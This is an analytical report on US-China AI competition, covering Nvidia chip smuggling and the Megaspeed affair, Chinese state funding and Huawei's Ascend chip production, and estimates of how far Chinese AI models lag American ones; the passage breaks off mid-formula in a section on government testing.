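**Smuggling.** Nvidia sells AI chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into servers for data centres and cloud companies. Until November 2026, a shipment to Malaysia needed no licence unless the buyer had a Chinese parent, so the offence could begin later, when someone sent the servers on to China. Officials call this diversion, which means moving controlled goods to a buyer or country that the licence or declared sale does not cover. Jensen Huang told members of Congress that the supply chain had "too many points of leakages" (NPR, *Nvidia's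 Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times*, 2026). Nvidia has developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology for checking where its chips are after the first sale, but Huang warned senators that not every customer or country would accept it (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

A Chinese company can rent computing power in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and train a model there without ever receiving a chip. This was largely legal until November 2026, although Morrison Foerster note that BIS now disputes the status of some past arrangements. The new licence requirement applies to data centres outside the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

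A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can order chips as a local buyer. The order needs a licence because the parent is Chinese, but a seller may see only the local company. In its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore tells exporters, data centres and chip factories to check customers' direct and indirect owners. That month, BIS put Apex Enterprise Solutions, among other companies, on the Entity List. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies Apex as Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. BIS cited a risk of diversion and did not accuse Apex of any particular purchase.

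A single company can use more than one of these routes. US officials suspect Megaspeed of moving chips to China, which would be a crime. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports a separate suspicion that the company sold Chinese companies remote access, which was largely legal at the time.

### How large is the flow?

Analysts often measure large stocks of chips by the electricity they use. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run 150,000 servers with 1.2 million chips, or somewhat fewer because cooling also uses electricity. That is roughly 500 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3.

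SemiAnalysis bases its estimate on its own supply-chain data. Nanos and colleagues write that for years more AI chips have left the countries that make and assemble them than have turned up in data centres outside China. They conclude that many of the missing chips are in China. Such a gap also includes chips in storage, chips in unreported data centres, and errors in either count. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data to subscribers, so the public cannot check the calculation.

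The public part of the argument uses trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. The two governments record different things: China records the country where the goods were made, while Taiwan records the country to which it sent them. If a Taiwanese factory sells a $400,000 server to a Malaysian company, which resells it to a Chinese one, Taiwan correctly records a $400,000 export to Malaysia and China correctly records a $400,000 import from Taiwan. The ratio is also high partly because Taiwan sends so few servers directly to China. It is good evidence that servers reach China through other countries, but it does not show which servers these are or whether anyone broke the law.

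Another difficulty is that AI servers share a customs code with ordinary servers, which need no licence. Nanos and colleagues use prices to tell them apart. They find that the average value per unit in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade rose steeply in 2026, to between $350,000 and $450,000. Ordinary servers cost far less, so AI servers probably make up most of the trade's value. The average is also higher than for American imports, which suggests that AI servers make up a larger share of this trade, though not that more of them are traded.

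The price argument is much better evidence than the 75-fold ratio, but it cannot show whether the servers were smuggled or legal, because BIS has licensed some sales of H20s and H200s to China and servers containing those chips are also expensive.

Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. That would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, with 220,000 chips that need a little under 0.3 gigawatts. The public statistics for 2026 account for only about a fifth of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private sources. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is the United States itself, from which dealers re-export chips, but they give the details only to subscribers.

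The main public estimate for renting comes from a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). It reports that Chinese companies could legally get "as much as a quarter of their computing power" from Nvidia chips in other countries, especially Malaysia. This upper limit depends on the companies' total computing power, which is uncertain partly because nobody knows how many smuggled chips they have. The Journal's figure does not overlap with SemiAnalysis's, which covers only chips inside China.

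Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) forecasts that American computing power in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese firms have, instead of 6 times, if the US government stopped smuggling, enforced its limits on renting and withdrew the H200 licences. If the American total were the same in both cases, those three routes would supply half of the Chinese total. The forecast comes from a model, however, and depends on assumptions about the same hidden trade.

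Suppliers have reacted to the November rule. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for such projects on hold.

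### Prosecutions

Since Trump returned to office, US prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November. The departments did not say how many defendants had been convicted.

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The Justice Department announced the pleas on 8 December 2025, the same day that Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. In an indictment made public in Florida in November 2025, prosecutors accused four people of sending 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and of trying to send 50 H200s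 and ten supercomputers containing H100s. Investigators stopped the H200 and supercomputer shipments.

These cases involve only thousands of chips. Even the "billions of dollars" in all six investigations would be well short of SemiAnalysis's estimate. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, a billion dollars buys 20,000 chips, and a million chips would cost $50 billion. Either most smuggling goes unpunished or the estimate is too high, and the court cases don't show which.

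### Megaspeed before the scandal

Megaspeed International runs data centres in South-East Asia and was an Nvidia customer. It used the name 7Road International until March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026), a Reuters timeline. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed the company's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. This account comes from the two departments' joint statement and is the best-documented part of the affair.

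Megaspeed later said that Alice Huang had left the company on 30 August 2025. She is not related to Jensen Huang. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that the two had been seen socialising and that federal investigators were looking into Megaspeed. A year later the newspaper reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had overseen a classified memo in spring 2026 warning senior officials that she and Jensen Huang were close. If that is right, parts of the government were worried about the relationship around the time Trump took Jensen Huang to Beijing in May 2026.

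### Resignation, return and blacklisting

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that a Chinese spy plot had targeted Jensen Huang. According to AFP's summary in *AI and spies* (2026), US intelligence officials believed that Alice Huang had been passing information to Beijing. The Times also cited unnamed sources who suspected Megaspeed of steering Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia replied that the relationship was not "unusual".

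On 10 November The Information, a technology news site, reported that an extramarital affair of Jensen Huang's had helped at least $7.5 billion worth of chips reach Chinese firms, or about 150,000 chips at the same price per server. Chips can reach a Chinese firm without entering China, and the joint statement from Commerce and Justice gave neither a quantity nor a value. Huang had acknowledged the affair on 8 November, and Nvidia's board opened an investigation. Shareholders sued, accusing Nvidia and Huang of concealing his ties to a suspected spy. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the spying allegations "entirely baseless vilification and smearing".

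Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. The next day Malaysian authorities said they were investigating Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, over the possible diversion of AI chips to other countries. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing, hired outside lawyers to investigate whether it had complied with export controls, and promised to work with the US government.

By then the Treasury and Commerce departments were in dispute over Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for not putting the company on the Entity List, and said several other departments had supported doing so "for months". The New York Times had reported on 9 November that Commerce stopped its investigation in 2025 and passed it to Justice after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators, saying that a senior Commerce official had agreed to this. Commerce officials replied that the senior official had neither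 told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered, according to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department.

In their joint statement, the two departments complained of "inaccurate information" in the press and said Justice's lead role followed from the June inspection, but they did not mention a pause. The accounts are partly compatible, because prosecutors might well ask Commerce to stand back if they thought contact with Nvidia could damage a criminal case. No public evidence shows that Nvidia's lawyer wanted the investigation stopped or got it stopped. The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is easier to establish. The company stayed off the Entity List for 17 months after the inspection, although BIS needs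 only a risk of diversion, not a conviction, to list a company.

Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, with what the company called "input" from senior US officials. Hours later, Commerce published its decision to put Megaspeed on the list (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). The decision covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Speedmatrix and the Alibaba subsidiary. Supplying them with anything covered by US export rules now requires a licence, which BIS will normally refuse.

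BIS said it listed the seven companies because of a "significant risk" that they were already helping to divert advanced chips or would do so later. That wording could apply to a company that had diverted nothing. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that investigations of Megaspeed were continuing in Singapore and the United States.

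### The December hearings

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports. Nvidia had long denied that smugglers were taking its most advanced chips to China. Huang said the smuggling happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold the chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

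Huang conceded less about Megaspeed. In his opening statement to the House, he said he did not believe that it had diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). He told the House committees that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites had found no evidence of smuggling, but he told senators that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centres. If Nvidia could not examine all the chips, its visits are weak evidence that none were missing.

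The dates also give reason to question Nvidia's caution. Jensen Huang said he learned of the US investigation in 2024, yet Nvidia did not stop selling to Megaspeed until June 2025, at least five months later. He told the House committees that he heard about the "no sell" decision only afterwards and did not know the reason for it. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company. The letters could be a better check on Huang's account than more testimony, since he answered "I do not recall" 138 times in the House interview.

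There is much less public evidence of spying than of smuggling. The New York Times reported that intelligence officials believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing, but officials cited by NPR said only that she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. The Wall Street Journal reported that her husband has significant ties to the Chinese government. None of these officials has published the underlying intelligence, and as of mid-November the Justice Department had not determined whether she was a Chinese intelligence officer.

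Jensen Huang denied giving her sensitive data and said it had "never crossed my mind" that she was a spy. He also said she had not lobbied him against export controls or asked him to seek permission for chip sales to China. He first said he did not believe she had ever had unmonitored access to his devices, but later said he thought he had once fallen asleep while she was in the room with them, in Shanghai in 2024. The chairmen of the two House committees accused him of "a willful blindness" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say*). The Shanghai incident would have given her an opportunity to copy company data, but no public evidence shows that she did.

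A Justice Department official told Newsweek on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia. This is the most direct official statement in their favour, but the official was anonymous and the investigation of Megaspeed was still open. The administration is also not neutral. Huang testified that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials assure Nvidia's board that Huang had done nothing unlawful and that his return would pose no national security risk.

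Shortly before the House committees released the transcript, Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that its own investigation had found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting and that it would delay its quarterly filings. The Senate committee wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to appear on 17 December to explain his department's part in the affair, and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not.

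## How does China fund AI and replace American chips?

Chinese companies that depend on smuggled or rented American chips can lose access to them whenever Washington tightens enforcement. The Chinese government is therefore paying for a domestic supply through investment funds, state banks and local subsidies, and it discourages companies from buying Nvidia's chips even when Washington allows the sale. The largest sums it has announced are commitments or targets that run for ten to twenty years, and it publishes little about what it has spent. Huawei still cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand. Its output is probably limited most by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory next to the processor.

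### What the official plans ask for

*Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), issued that August by the State Council, China's cabinet, is the most detailed statement of the AI+ programme. It sets adoption targets of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 for smart devices, such as AI phones, connected cars and robots, and for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The cabinet did not define adoption, so phones with AI features could account for much of any reported success. It also promised developers support for AI chips, open-source models and "patient capital", meaning money from investors who can wait years for a return.

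The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets national policy until 2030. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, shows that the government promises to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications" and to use "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and other weak points in China's supply chains. The plan does not say what these measures are. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* reports a clue from the Central Party School's journal, where an article cited the American and European chip laws, with their "massive subsidies", as examples of such measures.

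Observers disagree about how much weight the plan gives to AI. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the tone "remarkably subdued" for a country with so many leading models. Both can be right, because the plan treats AI mainly as a tool for the rest of the economy. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* likewise concludes that Beijing is prioritizing broad use of practical applications over focusing on the frontier alone.

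Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The plan has one phrase about it, in a passage on algorithms: "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, and a commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* points out that the term has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. A separate list of research projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" under brain science. Neither the plan nor the AI+ document makes superhuman AI a goal.

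These documents are good evidence of what Beijing asks of its officials, but weaker evidence of what Chinese companies want to build. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, for example, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI. The plan also leaves room for a larger effort by providing for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", which would be well suited to training frontier models.

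### The money

Most of the figures for Chinese AI funding measure commitments, and some of them overlap.

| Instrument | Size | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund (2024) | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | registered capital, which investors pay in over several years |
| National AI fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | registered capital, partly from the chip fund |
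| National venture guidance fund (2025) | nearly 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) | 20-year target, including local and private money |
| Shanghai computing vouchers (2025) | 600 million yuan ($84 million) | announced budget |
| Shenzhen computing vouchers | 500 million yuan ($70 million) a year | ceiling |
| Cheap electricity | up to half of the power bill | largest reported discount; no national total |
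| Bank loans to small and medium technology firms | 3.63 trillion yuan (about $520 billion) | outstanding loans in all fields, end of 2025 |

The chip fund buys shares in chipmakers and their suppliers instead of giving grants, so it can recover its money if they succeed. Investors have promised it 344 billion yuan, about as much as its two predecessors combined. Six big state banks committed 114 billion yuan of this, a third of the total, and told their shareholders in 2024 that they expected to pay it over ten years. Much of the fund's money may therefore not reach a chip company until the 2030s. The chip fund is also one of the two founding investors in the national AI fund, so adding the two funds' totals counts some money twice.

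A guidance fund puts state money into smaller funds, whose managers raise the rest from local governments and private investors and then choose which companies to invest in. In March 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, announced a guidance fund through which it hopes to attract a total of one trillion yuan for all advanced technologies. The government launched the fund that December and set up three regional funds, each with planned capital of more than 50 billion yuan.

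An even larger number, 10 trillion yuan, is a forecast, not a budget. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that the NDRC's head cited a projection that the output of AI-related industries would exceed that amount by 2030.

Computing vouchers help companies that use chips: when a start-up rents computing power from a data centre, the city pays part of the bill. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, Shanghai's vouchers would buy about 42 million chip-hours if they covered the whole bill. That is 15 times what V3's training took, but a cluster of 100,000 chips would use it up in 18 days. The vouchers matter to small companies, but frontier developers need far more computing power.

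Electricity discounts favour Chinese chips. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management writes in the DigiChina collection that they have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres with Chinese processors. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same output. At half price, a data centre using 50% more electricity would pay 25% less for power than one using H20s at full price, so the largest discounts more than offset the Chinese chips' lower efficiency.

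Bank loans are the largest sum in the table and the only one that measures money already paid out. But borrowers must repay them, so the subsidy is only what the banks give up by charging less or taking more risk than a commercial lender would. Nobody publishes that amount. The loans are growing quickly. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the same collection that in March 2026 some big banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30%.

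### Steering buyers away from Nvidia

In July 2025, just after Washington promised to allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, meaning hidden ways to control it or take data from it. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Because this was guidance rather than a published ban, companies had no rule to challenge and Beijing could change course quietly. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks about keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology had offended Chinese leaders.

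The next step was stricter but covered fewer buyers. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, describes guidance that new data centres with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips. Under the guidance, projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. A Reuters review of government tenders found that AI data centre projects had attracted more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, so the guidance affects a large market.

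According to Sun, the Ministry of Finance has also proposed that public buyers apply a 20% discount to domestic products when comparing bids. A Chinese system priced at 120 million yuan would count as 96 million and beat a foreign one at 100 million, although the buyer would still pay the full 120 million.

Beijing's handling of the H200 is the clearest test of its priorities, because the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In July 2026 The Information reported that China would let companies buy limited quantities for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to give priority to Chinese chips for inference. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company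 up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

By November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Buyers clearly wanted more, since an eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier.

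The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in its latest quarter, from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. The earlier server price works out at roughly $35,000 a chip, so $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips. Either most of the stock came from earlier quarters and resellers, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

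Beijing has been more relaxed about weaker chips. *China may let Alibaba, ByteDance buy Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that officials planned to approve purchases of that graphics card, which US rules allow. Reuters then reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. If Beijing allows these orders to be delivered, it will be admitting that Chinese factories cannot yet supply everyone.

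The US and Chinese governments are now both pushing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. In July 2026, Liu's *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* cited market sources who said Beijing was directly pressing big AI companies to use more of them. In December, after the new US limits on renting chips abroad, ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers.

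### How Huawei makes an Ascend chip

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI chips. Making and selling one takes a design, a factory, memory and software, and Huawei is strongest in design.

Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, in one package. It does about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 800 × 16 = 12,800, about four fifths of the H100's. Huawei planned its successor, the 950, for 2026 with a lower TPP of about 8,000. The company makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 of the 910C chips did about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-chip system but used about four times as much electricity. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that at an event in September, Huawei moved up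 the training version of its next chip, the 960, by nine months and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

**Manufacture.** US rules have prevented TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, so Huawei now relies on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML makes the machines for this, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. SMIC uses older machines, which need several passes to print the finest layers. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors that lower the yield, the share of dies that work. The Financial Times put the yield of Huawei's 910C at close to 40% in early 2025.

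SMIC reported capacity of about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month in September 2026, up 10% in a year, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts dies. The figure covers all SMIC's products, most of them older types of chip, so it is a poor guide to how many Ascends the company can make. An industry expert quoted in the article says the most advanced printing machines remain a bottleneck.

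High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips and lets an AI processor move data quickly. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the US government restricted sales in December 2024, so their output of AI chips since then has depended partly on how long the stock lasts. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume by late November 2026. Huawei ships what it calls its own HBM but does not name the supplier.

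The Japanese technology site すまほん!! reports in *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) that Huawei will present an HBM design at an engineering conference in February 2027. The presentation would show that Huawei can design the part, but not that a Chinese factory can make millions of them. The shortage has also raised prices. Russia's CNews reports in *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) that Chinese companies raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% within two months as memory became more expensive.

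**Software.** Developers have written AI programs for Nvidia's CUDA software for almost two decades. Moving to Ascend means adapting them to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and finding new faults. This is harder for training than for inference, because training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks without serious errors. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model on Ascend chips, and had gone back to Nvidia for training while using Ascend for inference. Inference on Ascend has since become easier. Tao notes that vLLM Ascend, an open-source project for running models on Huawei's chips, lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Beijing's decision to reserve imported H200s for training is consistent with Ascend being better suited to inference.

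### How many chips in 2026?

Huawei does not publish its output, and the main public forecasts for 2026 date from September 2025. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. SemiAnalysis expected memory supply to limit production. It forecast that CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory for computers, could produce about 2 million HBM stacks that year. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so this would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips once the stockpile of foreign HBM runs out.

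TPP makes these forecasts comparable:

- low: 250,000 × 12,800 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 200,000 H100s
- planned 910Cs: 600,000 × 12,800 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 490,000 H100s
- high, if all 1.6 million dies were of the 910C type: 800,000 × 12,800 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 650,000 H100s

The highest figure assumes that Huawei met its plan and had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Downing found that nobody in China was making HBM in volume in November, which suggests that the true figure is in the lower half of the range, unless Huawei still had a large stockpile or an undisclosed supplier. The range excludes other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba.

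An H200 counts as one H100 on this measure. If the reported stock in Hong Kong is real, Beijing was therefore keeping out nearly as much computing power as Huawei could make in 2026 under the most optimistic forecast.

### Do the subsidies work?

Supporters of the policy can point to an industry that barely existed when the first chip fund began in 2014. The national funds invested in SMIC and the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC through years when private investors might have given up. SMIC now makes AI processors without the best chipmaking machines. Downing describes a record year for both memory companies, but this is weaker evidence for the policy than it seems, because rising memory prices have helped producers worldwide. Domestic AI chips have also found customers. Sun writes that Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips and built clusters of domestic chips that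 serve more than 400 clients.

There is also plenty of evidence of waste. Wuhan Hongxin, a start-up with local government backing, planned a 128 billion yuan chip factory but had collapsed by 2021 without making a chip. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against the president of the chip fund and several other managers. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina collection that local governments built data centres to meet targets, often without checking power supplies or demand.

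China has had idle data centres and a shortage of AI chips at the same time. Small, scattered sites are hard to use for large jobs, and they compete with the big cloud companies for the same few processors. Only about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing runs in the cloud, against roughly 60% in the United States, according to figures from a state-backed think tank that Schaefer cites. The new plan is partly meant to fix this through tighter control over where data centres go and a national network that sends work to underused ones. Schaefer thinks the state can achieve more this way than by trying to speed up chip research.

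Solar power is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for Beijing. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University notes in the same collection that state support helped create an industry that can now make about 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year. That is three times what China installed in 2025, so the policy produced both world leadership and a glut. But Chinese solar companies could buy the machines they needed, while chipmakers cannot get extreme ultraviolet lithography machines even with more money.

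Much of the spending looks poor as a commercial investment, but it can be worthwhile as insurance against losing access to foreign chips, even if most projects fail, provided that a few produce chips China could not otherwise get. It is hard to tell how much credit the subsidies deserve for that, because Chinese chipmakers also gained customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia but were prevented by US export controls.

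Subsidies for buyers are the hardest to justify. Vouchers, cheap electricity and import limits all increase demand for Chinese chips, but Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. Keeping H200s out mainly leaves Chinese developers with less computing power, although it also pushes them to adapt their software. Money for factories and memory addresses the actual shortage, but it takes years to have an effect. In Rhodium Group's scenario of strict US enforcement, American computing power in 2030 is 17 times that of Chinese companies if China's chip production grows slowly, and five times if it grows fast.

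## How big is the American lead, and do export controls explain it?

In tests during 2026, the best Chinese models were from under two months to about eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the test and the date. The American lead in compute is larger. Rhodium Group forecasts that in 2027 the United States will have six times as much compute as Chinese companies, or twelve times as much if Washington fully enforces its export controls. The controls explain part of the compute lead. Nobody can yet say how much of the lead in models they explain, because Chinese companies have used smuggled and rented American chips all along and American companies also have more money to spend.

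### Counting the months

To measure the lag in months, analysts combine the results of many tests into one score and check when American models reached the level of the best Chinese one. One such score is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Much of that record is old, since the average goes back to before reasoning models existed.

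Companies release models every few weeks or months, so progress comes in jumps, and the measured lag depends on which release the analyst counts from. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The lag is eight months if counted from the January model, which scored just below it, and two months if counted from the July model, which scored just above. A smooth line through the American scores passes 105 in April, which gives a lag of five months. The blogger scaling01 describes these options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers the smooth line.

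The choice also changes real results. Epoch AI finds that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models (most of them Chinese) trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. It also finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. Both the four-month and seven-month figures can be right if American companies were moving faster than the long-run trend in early 2026.

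The evidence for Alibaba's Qwen is weaker. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads*, a secondary source from April 2026, puts Qwen3.5-Omni within three points of the top American models on the same index. At 14 points a year, that gap is under three months, shorter than the shortest Chinese lag Epoch AI itself reports, so the figure may well be too favourable to Qwen.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

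Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, followed on 23 October. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, gives it 55 points on an index that combines ten tests, including office tasks, programming and research-level physics (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). K3 had earlier scored 57, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at about a fifth of the cost (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*). The two scores almost certainly come from different versions of the index, so the lower one does not mean that the model got worse. Just before K3.1 Pro appeared,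 the leading model had 58 points and the best open-weight model was 12 points behind (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*), so K3 can have scored no more than 46 on the October version.

On launch day, only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58 points, scored higher than K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 each. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) notes that the new model also passed its Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Moonshot AI now offers the weights for download on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face.

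By 4 December K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In six weeks the gap between the best open and closed models had narrowed from 12 points to 3, then widened again to nearly 12. Headlines about parity or a widening gap often reflect only who released a model most recently.

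The lag in months changed much less. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, so K3.1 Pro was under two months behind when K3.1 Pro came out and two to three months behind in early December. EconoTimes gives a similar figure, 93 days, from a different index.

### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, estimates a longer lag. Its report on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, published on 1 May, put the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). V4 Pro was then the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. Six months earlier, CAISI had said the same of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

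The method comes from school examinations. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question, and assumes that

probability of success = σ(θ − δ)

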